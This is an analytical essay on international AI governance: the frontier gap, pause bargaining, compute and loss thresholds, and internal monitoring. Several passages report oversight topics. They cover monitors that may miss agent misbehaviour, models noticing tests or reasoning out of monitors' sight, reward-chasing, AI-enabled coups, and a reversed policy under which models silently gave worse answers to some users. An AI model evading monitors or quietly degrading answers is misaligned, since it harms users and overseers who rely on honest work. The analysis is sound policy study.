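| From 8 to 5.5 months (AISI, hacking) | 8 | 7.7 | 10.5 |

If progress ran at 1.4 times its old pace, the shorter lag that AISI measured would have left the gap in hacking ability almost unchanged. At 1.9 times, the gap would have grown by about a third, even though open models had cut their lag by two and a half months. METR's estimates are for general capability, and AISI saw especially rapid progress in hacking, so the result for hacking might be different.

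Epoch AI also measured the gap directly, and it grew much less than the second row would imply. The average gap for open models was about 7 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate and 8 points for the first months of 2026. Tech Jack Solutions gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the later figure, so the gap may not have grown. One reason for the small change could be that models released in early 2026 hardly showed the acceleration that METR found partly from internal models. The best public score rose by about 1.1 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026, and by about 1.6 points a month from April to October. If open models' lag in time has stayed the same since the spring, their gap in points has probably widened.

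The released models somewhat support the prediction that frontier development will spread to many actors. Frontier progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2026, and open models sped up enough to stay within a few months of the frontier. Google has returned to the top group after falling behind. These facts are hard to reconcile with any developer already having a lead that competitors can't close. But followers as a group have not narrowed the gap, and their results are weaker on long tasks and ordinary work than on short tests.

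Leads that had only just begun to compound would produce much the same data. In the earlier example of two isolated developers, with r at 2 and a six-month lag, the leader's advantage in software efficiency grew from 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold in the first six months after both had automated their research. That would widen the gap on the ECI by about half a point, too little to detect in scores that are uncertain by several points. AI assistance has probably been the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration for less than a year, and the company's internal models may be further ahead than its public ones. The measurements are therefore evidence against a lead that is already out of reach, but they provide little evidence about whether one is starting to form.

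## What international rules would face with one or two leading developers

If a compounding lead has begun that the test scores don't yet show, and only one or two developers remain at the frontier in a few years, parts of international rule-making would get easier. Each party to a limit needs some way to check on every other party, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parties. Two developers form one pair, six form 15, and 40 form 780.

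Inspectors would probably have fewer sites to visit, though one company can spread its work over many data centres and rent some of them from competitors. Responsibility would also be clearer, because if an AI system did something that only one company's models could do, investigators would know which company to question.

### The White House accord as a short list

An American agreement shows how a rule for a short list of companies works, although it binds nobody abroad. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the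 monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent board committee receives all their reports.

Six parties can agree quickly, as the Trump AI accord shows. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea at a state dinner the week before the signing and circulated a draft. But the text was one page long, came largely from a company it was meant to restrain, and set no penalties or dates. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

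Not all of the accord's six signatories are close to the frontier. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were near the top of Epoch AI's index in late October 2026, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. The extra signatories do little harm, since the list still includes the leading developers. But if five of the six fell behind, the accord's effect on the frontier would depend entirely on the sixth, which could withdraw without penalty.

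The signatories' interests would also diverge. They have promised to meet regularly to set common standards. While they are roughly equal, each can accept a burdensome standard because its rivals bear the same burden. Once one is far ahead, the others have reason to propose limits that slow only the leader, and the leader has reason to weaken those limits.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but did not sign it. If the frontier shrinks to one or two companies, Microsoft and Amazon may matter little as developers, but they would matter more as owners of the data centres that such companies rent, because they could enforce a limit by cutting off access to the chips.

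### A pause offered to a leader with a short or a long lead

A leading developer's willingness to accept a limit depends on what it would give up. Suppose it believes some future AI system will give a lasting advantage to whoever builds it first. It values building that system safely at 100, a rival building it safely at 40, and a disaster at 0. It thinks the chance of disaster is 20%, or 10% if the builder first spends a year on safety work.

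Its chance of building the system first is 60% with a two-month lead and 95% with an eighteen-month lead. A six-month lead would give it 75%, no lead 50%, and a ten-month deficit 10%. If it carries on with an eighteen-month lead, the expected value is therefore

0.8 × (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40) = 77.6

Other governments now propose a one-year pause, which could be either a freeze or a ceiling. A freeze would stop every developer at its current level. A ceiling would stop anyone from going beyond the leader's current level but let the others catch up to it.

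| The leader's choice | Value with a two-month lead | Value with an eighteen-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 60.8 | 77.6 |
| Stop alone for a year | 37.8 | 75.5 |
| Join a freeze | 68.4 | 87.3 |
| Join a ceiling | 63.0 | 75.5 |

If the lead is two months, either kind of pause is better than carrying on. The follower reaches the ceiling after two months and then has to stop too, so the leader loses its small advantage but gains most of a year for safety work. (The table counts the follower's ten-month stop as a full year.) If the lead is eighteen months, the follower doesn't reach the ceiling during the pause, so the ceiling stops only the leader. The last row therefore has the same value as stopping alone, and the leader refuses.

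The leader would still accept a freeze. By the same calculation, so would a follower eighteen months behind, since a freeze is worth 38.7 to it and carrying on is worth 34.4. But the follower would hold out for the ceiling, which is worth 47.0 to it. A freeze is also much harder to enforce because it has to bind every developer that might catch up, however far behind it is today. Negotiators would no longer have the short list of developers that made a concentrated frontier attractive to them.

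These numbers are invented, and the answer depends largely on two of them. One is the leader's estimate of the danger. If a year of safety work always halves the risk, a leader with a two-month lead accepts the ceiling when it puts the initial risk above about 15%, while one with an eighteen-month lead accepts it only above about 24%. The other is the value the leader places on a rival succeeding safely. At the original 20% risk, that value must be at least 23 for the leader with the short lead to accept the ceiling, and at least 53 for the leader with the long lead. A company that could tolerate a competitor winning might therefore agree to the ceiling when a government that feared foreign domination would not.

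A developer that expects to win can reject an agreement even when its lead is short. If a developer two months ahead expects its lead to compound, it may put its chance of finishing first at 95%. Carrying on is then worth 77.6 to it, compared with 63 for accepting a ceiling that wipes out its lead. Negotiators would probably do best to seek limits while the leading developers are still unsure who will win.

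The example leaves out cheating, which would make any pause less attractive to an honest party. It also leaves out financial incentives. Fortune (2026) said the coordinated pause that Anthropic favours was unlikely while three of the main laboratories were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### The host state's veto

The company's home government also has to agree to international rules. If the only frontier developer is American, a treaty without the United States would not limit it. With one leader in the United States and another in China, either government could block a treaty. American policy in 2026 makes refusal a real possibility. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of the American delegation's speech at the summit.

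A government that benefits from the lead has a further reason to protect it. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let American officials examine their new models before release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) later objected to a confidential review process that would give the federal government priority access to frontier systems. Such access helps officials find dangers early, but it may also let their intelligence agencies use a model that no other country has. A government in that position is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

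On the other hand, a host government that does want limits can impose them by ordinary law, which is faster than negotiating a treaty and which courts and police can enforce. The American export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an example. With only one or two leading developers, international rules would therefore depend heavily on one or two governments. Other countries would have little recourse if the policy changed after an election.

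### Systems that never leave the company

Many rules apply only once a company releases a model, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. A leader without close rivals could keep its best model internal for a long time, and officials who review models before public release might never receive it.

Some existing rules cover companies' internal use of AI. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state summaries every quarter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to describe how each model is used, including in developing other models. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither specifies what information developers must give about internal use.

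The proposed disclosures cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. A developer would report, for example, how long its models work without human steering and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The rules would apply to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, even if customers can also use it. Otherwise, a developer could release a model and then stop reporting its internal use. Developers would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

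Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, offers three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how the company built the first measure. Staff collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on Epoch AI's six-level scale.

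Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. A regulator that received one report each February would have had no sign of this rise until months after it happened, which is a good argument for something like the 90-day interval.

In August, one monitoring system blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents. Another checked completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people reviewed only the 50 or so most serious. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behavior.

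Compute may be the most useful of the three measures for a treaty, because inspectors could check a company's account against its chips and electricity use. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But Anthropic's snapshot covers a single week in July, and a company subject to a binding limit could choose a flattering week. None of the three directly measures how fast capabilities are improving or how far ahead the company is.

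### Inspecting a leader that has no peers

If five companies published these figures, inspectors could ask why one reported half as much automation as the rest, but with a single leader, they could compare its figures only with its own earlier ones. In the measurement of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, a comparison with other developers' models raised the possibility that Anthropic's earlier scores had been misleadingly low. Without other developers near the frontier, that possibility might have gone unnoticed.

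An evaluator may also come to depend on the leader for access. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR kept the right to disclose that the company had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on that material, so readers would at least know if something important was missing. A leader that did not need to prove itself to customers or regulators could refuse even this condition, and the evaluator would have no comparable company to study instead.

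Outside inspectors can still find problems when there are no similar developers to compare. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from more than one organisation, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Several evaluators who reach their conclusions separately could partly make up for the lack of similar developers, provided the company does not choose all of the evaluators.

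Charnock and colleagues warn that publicly disclosing a large shift of compute towards internal research could also push competitors to speed up their own research. They suggest giving the public high-level summaries and sharing confidential details with regulators and trusted third parties. That works better within a country than between countries, because the foreign governments with most reason to worry about a leading developer are also the least likely to be trusted.

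### How excluded states might respond

Countries without a frontier developer could ask for something in return for accepting the leader's position, as states without nuclear weapons did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised them help with civilian nuclear power. They could also pool their money to fund a rival project. Those that make equipment for the chip industry could withhold it, and those with capable intelligence services could try to steal the leader's model.

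The most dangerous response is sabotage, discussed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would see a rival's attempt to use superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to gain control as a threat to its survival. If the attempt succeeded, the rival could dominate it, and if the rival lost control of the system, everyone might suffer. They also argue that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, so each power can stop the others and an aggressive bid for dominance invites an attack.

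Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and say it already describes the position of the leading powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that states agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections.

Even a modest threat of sabotage could change the leader's choice in the bargaining example. Suppose successful sabotage would erase the eighteen-month lead, so that carrying on was worth only 56. If the leader thought the chance of this was above about 10%, it would prefer the ceiling it had refused. Deterrence could therefore give the leader an incentive to accept limits despite a long lead.

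In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would work like nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the attacker must guess how far the rival's hidden work has progressed. A strike on another nuclear power's territory could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent, and it might gain the attacker only a few months if the target had a spare data centre.

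Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to superintelligence deterrence is that progress is hard to see (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025). Automated research probably makes this worse, because satellites can photograph a new data centre but not a better training method that runs on the same chips. If progress also speeds up, a rival has less time to notice and decide, and may strike on weak evidence because it fears missing its chance.

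Measures of how much of a developer's internal research AI leads could therefore calm excluded states or alarm them. A government that could verify that the share was only 26% might decide to wait, but it might attack if the share jumped to 90% in one quarter. It would be hard to design reporting that always reassures governments, so a notification rule would need an agreed response other than sabotage, such as an automatic pause while inspectors investigate.

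### A leader beyond the reach of rules

The deterrence argument assumes that other states can still hurt the leader, but a single leader could become too powerful for anyone to enforce rules against it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how this could happen within a country. AI systems could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, just as they could replace researchers who might object inside a company. If one small group also has exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, persuasion and strategy, its opponents have no comparable defense.

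International rules would be vulnerable in a similar way. A treaty deters violations only if the other parties can detect and punish them. Both become difficult if those parties rely on the leader's AI to defend their networks, run public services or analyse inspection data. The leader might not need to break the treaty openly, since it could make enforcement too damaging for everyone else.

A company alone would find this hard to achieve, because its data centres need power, chips and land, and its host government can send in the police. It seems more plausible to me that a company and a government would act together, with officials using the company's systems to escape elections or courts at home and treaties abroad. The host state, which would normally enforce the rules against the company, would then be helping to evade them.

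Milder forms of private rule-making already exist. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski recalls an Anthropic policy under which its models could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. The company reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects more to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make than to the policy itself. He proposes a well-funded public research commons so that scientists can reach the frontier without joining a private laboratory, though he concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies.

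### A leader that can afford to slow down

There is also a safety argument for concentration. In the bargaining example, a leader that stops alone for a year loses 23 points if its lead is two months, but only about 2 if its lead is eighteen months. At a slightly higher estimate of the danger, the leader with the longer lead would stop without a treaty. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supports this argument. Teams in the model can gain speed by neglecting safety, and adding more teams can increase the danger. Letting teams know more about each other's capabilities can also increase it, so disclosure does not always help in the model.

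At least one leading developer says it wants to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He called for coordination and did not announce that Anthropic would stop alone. The example predicts this for a leader with close rivals, and it is no evidence of what he would do with an eighteen-month lead.

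A leader may also not know that it can wait without losing its lead. Rivals keep their best models private too, so a company that believes it is eighteen months ahead may be only six months ahead. Its investors may object to a year without a better product. The people who choose caution can also lose their jobs to less cautious people, and the company would still have its lead.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he wants to slow. OpenAI said in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone. Anthropic accepts part of this in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for a larger role for governments on the grounds that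 AI is advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

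## What international rules would face with many capable developers

Regulators know which company to inspect when one company dominates. But if cheaper training and copying let dozens of developers reach a dangerous capability, any list of covered developers will soon be out of date. Drafters then need to define who is covered by something measurable, and so far they have mostly chosen training compute.

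### How a compute threshold selects its parties

The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission can change the threshold. California's SB 53, as the National Law Review explains, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

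These thresholds work only if dangerous abilities take at least that much compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a colleague of Kaplan's confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Those models therefore stay below the threshold even under California's broad definition of training.

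Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53, because a single model above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a transparency report with each release applies only to models above the threshold. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26, even if it did nothing to slow its research. SB 53 would not apply to such a company if it had never trained a model above the threshold. The company would still need enormous compute for experiments and synthetic data, but a threshold for single runs does not count that compute.

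### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a threshold *T* exactly matches the compute needed for some dangerous capability, and training efficiency then improves *g*-fold a year. After *t* years, the matching threshold is

*T* / *g*^*t*

The threshold therefore has to halve every ln 2 / ln *g* years. The table starts from 10^26 operations. A training run of that size costs about $174 million on H100s rented at $2.50 an hour and running at 40% of their peak speed. The last column rests on an invented but plausible assumption that five developers train models with more than 10^26 operations today and that every tenfold cut in the threshold brings in four times as many.

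| Yearly efficiency gain | Threshold must halve every | Threshold after two years | Cost of a run at that threshold | Developers covered after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4.8 million | 43 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^24 | $1.7 million | 80 |
| 16 times | 3.0 months | 3.9 × 10^23 | $0.7 million | 141 |
| 36 times | 2.3 months | 7.7 × 10^22 | $0.1 million | 374 |

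The lower rows are probably more relevant than the first, because the threshold has to keep up with followers' efficiency, which probably improves faster than the leaders'. Growing budgets would raise the counts further. Even 43 parties form 903 pairs that would have to trust or inspect one another. Most of the parties would be harmless, since a developer that spends $5 million on outdated methods doesn't get the dangerous model.

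California's procedure for updating its threshold is too slow for any of these rates. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* provides for a yearly report from the Department of Technology on whether to change the definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would then have to act on it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold that has to last until the next yearly review must start at one-sixth of what the capability currently requires. Drafters also don't know the rate. Epoch AI's range is 2- to 50-fold a year, so the right threshold a year from now could be between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25.

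Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to 机器之心. A single tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about 15 months of efficiency gains if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, and about 10 months if it falls sixteenfold.

The decay may eventually slow, because many innovations help small training runs less than large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). This somewhat reduces the concern about hobbyists, but does little to reduce it for companies that can afford training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

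Drafters could instead let the threshold follow the frontier, which would keep the number of parties small. But a threshold of this kind stops covering a dangerous capability at about the time dozens of developers acquire it. California leans toward this approach, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs that the definition should apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". The legislature acknowledged in the text of the law (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) that models from smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may need further legislation later.

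New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by California's SB 53 (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*), so a mistake in that law's definition may spread.

### Pretraining loss as a trigger

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California's department to favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets all three criteria fairly well, which explains why legislators keep using it even though it measures capability badly. The alternatives tend to measure capability better but meet these criteria less well.

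In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argues for tracking pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026). The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This average is also the logarithm of perplexity. A lower loss means a better model. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a series of "common limits" that take into account loss and other measurements. They would not go past each one until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

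Loss has three advantages. It summarises broad ability in one number, it has no maximum score, unlike ordinary tests, and it can be measured before reinforcement learning starts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, and the company's unreleased November model had already reached 0.732.

That leaves little time to agree on a first limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before then. At the new rate, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's range about two and a half months after the November model and leave it less than two months later. At the old rate, reaching the range would have taken a year and a half. The faster fall may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI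 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is, but reports that Toby Ord suspects so and that OpenAI admits its test text is short.

Kaplan replied two weeks later by publishing Anthropic's own losses and explaining why he would not use them as a limit. He first objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

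| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's data show a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with scores rising from 130 to 140.5 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet that all had a loss of 0.279.

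His second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. Customers would not notice, because they don't choose a model by its loss. To look worse on a broad capability test, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

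The third objection is that developers under the limit could train smaller base models and rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores in ways nobody intended. Kaplan offers some evidence that this would be a bad trade. Among four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together, automated audits found less misaligned behaviour in those with stronger base models, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could account for part of the improvement. Stronger base models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it, which was why Pachocki wanted a limit on pretraining. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models will improve too, though this is partly a hope.

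Comparing developers is a further, smaller problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token and the one that divides it into 1,500 has 0.6. Measuring loss per character would correct for this, provided everyone used the same text. Davidmanheim worries more about procedure, arguing that a rule should not leave it to others to show why it needs adjusting.

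With many developers, a loss limit would have another gap. A company that starts from somebody else's open weights could build a dangerous model by reinforcement learning alone. It would do no pretraining, so it would have no loss to report.

### Capability tests, company size and research compute

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure capability after all training, test whether a model can escape monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would likewise track how much of the development work AI does and whether developers are getting better at monitoring it.

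If a rule depends on a capability test, a developer learns whether the rule applies only after training the model. If 40 developers each had to submit a model every 90 days, evaluators would have to do about 160 assessments a year. METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year. At that rate, the work would require about 85 full-time staff with METR's skills and the trust of all 40 companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host outside evaluators, but a developer in a country outside the international agreement would not have to.

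Company size is much easier to check. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists tests of scale that include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, $500 million in yearly AI research spending, and more than 500 employees working on AI. A company would also need to control AI systems above a capability threshold set by a new commission, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

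Automated research makes a developer's size a worse guide to its capability. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million, half of what the capital test requires, to automate AI research, and a company that succeeded in automating it might never need 500 employees. Financial tests are also harder to apply to government laboratories and private firms abroad than to companies that publish accounts.

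A rule could also select developers by rank. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports on a bill that would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving laboratories can use for recursive self-improvement, with the caps changing quarterly. Such a rule would cover five laboratories however many developers there are. But if the sixth-fastest laboratory is almost as fast as the fifth, it has a reason to stay sixth until it is ready to overtake all five.

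The simplest response is to drop the threshold. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) call for baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing both during training and before release. Under them, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Universal coverage avoids having to choose which parties to cover, but inspectors still have to decide whom to visit first, so they will probably use some threshold to plan their work.

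*Pacing* proposals, which aim to slow frontier development deliberately, often target research instead of finished models. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, explains that if a rule limits only what developers train, they keep accumulating better methods, and the pause may end abruptly once a rival steals those methods. He prefers a cap on research compute.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such a cap would work. Each company records every job on its chips, including who started it and what data it used. AI systems and people sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. In the paper's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses much of the rest to serve customers. The cap applies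 even if no single training run is large, so it avoids the weakness shown by Kaplan's figures.

Such rules are weakest in their definitions. An experiment on making a model follow instructions better may count as safety research or as product development, and it may also improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful work as capabilities research, because wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than letting important capabilities work through. Companies could also run unrecorded jobs on rented chips. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of the audits too weak to verify a slowdown if companies want to cheat, but they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures.

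Six percent of a large company's compute is still a lot. If OpenAI had misreported 6% of what it used at the end of 2025, it could have hidden about 105,000 H100-equivalents. Capping the share of compute makes little sense for a small company, because 20% of a large company's compute is more than most start-ups have in total. The cap would have to apply only to companies above a minimum number of chips, and that minimum would go out of date too if AI researchers keep learning to get the same results from fewer experiments.

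### MIRI's draft agreement

A treaty could avoid some of these definitions by controlling chips. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with current methods, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would remain legal but be monitored. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and inspectors would verify how they used it.

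The figures are reasonably consistent. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could exceed the lower limit in under three weeks but would need five years to exceed the upper one.

Gains in training efficiency would undo this. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train with today's methods, 16 chips could train one within a year once efficiency had risen sixfold annually for about three and a half years, or sixteenfold annually for a little over two. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient or the agreement harder to verify. If the ban cut efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, reaching that point would take 15 years.

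How long the draft would remain effective thus depends largely on the research ban, which is also the hardest part to enforce. Barnett's count suggests that people could have discovered about half of the important pretraining techniques with eight H100s, fewer than the draft would require anyone to register. Inspectors could watch the few thousand people with relevant expertise, since most of them work for known employers and publish or change jobs in public. Watching them would become less useful as AI systems take over the research, because a small group with an open-weight model and a few chips might do work that once required a team whose absence from conferences people would have noticed.

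### Plan A and the dispute over it

The Plan A proposal takes the opposite approach to research. It would require developers to publish their algorithmic advances and governments to monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. According to backslashN's summary of the reasoning, publication is safe as long as nobody can use the new methods on unmonitored chips.

Unlike MIRI's approach, publication prevents any participant from building up a secret lead in methods and lets inspectors know what a given number of chips can achieve. But hidden projects can use every published improvement too, so their few chips become more useful each month. The monitored projects therefore have to make enough progress, presumably including on safety, before the hidden ones become dangerous.

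After Kaplan's article appeared, the commenter backslashN argued that this moment might be close or already here, because frontier models took much less compute than people had assumed. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long. Training a frontier model takes less compute than expected, and if this is because better methods are easy to find, the amount needed will also fall faster.

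Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest. Fable 5 may have taken about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Methods that became available later in 2026 might reduce that to 10^26, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. He guesses that the next large model, whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If the most dangerous capabilities appear only in models of that size, hidden projects are still far from them.

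The time at stake depends on what inspectors miss. If they overlooked 800 H100s, those chips would perform about 10^25 operations in a year. The table gives the time until a year of computing on those chips would be enough, if all advances are public.

| Compute that a dangerous model takes with today's methods | Efficiency gains of 6 times a year | Efficiency gains of 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|
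| 3 × 10^25 (well below California's threshold) | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10^26 (Nesov's guess for Fable 5's level) | 15 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 × 10^27 (his guess for Anthropic's next large model) | 34 months | 22 months |

Nesov's correction helps, but it adds months to the plan rather than decades. In the middle column (sixfold), moving from the first row to the second adds eight months. The larger gain in the third row assumes that nothing at Fable 5's level is dangerous enough to matter. Better inspection helps by a similar amount. If inspectors overlook 80 chips instead of 800, every figure in the middle column rises by 15 months.

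Both sides treat the yearly gain as fixed, but the plan's rules would change it. Monitored projects with huge clusters would find many of the advances, and a treaty could slow those projects. Halving the pace of progress, from sixfold to about 2.4-fold a year, would double every figure in that column. Plan A's supporters would then have twice as long before hidden projects became dangerous, but their own projects would also learn half as fast.

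### After the weights are public

Limits on training don't restrict people who download a finished model. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Once thousands of people have copied an open model, nobody has a complete list of the copies, and they run without any contact with the developer. Users can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

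One release is enough, so the number of developers matters more here than it does for most rules. Suppose each developer with a dangerous model has a 5% chance of publishing its weights in a given year. With *n* developers acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^*n*

If each developer's chance is 5%, the overall risk is 14% with three developers and 87% with 40. To bring the risk with 40 developers down to 14%, a treaty would have to cut each one's chance to about 0.4%.

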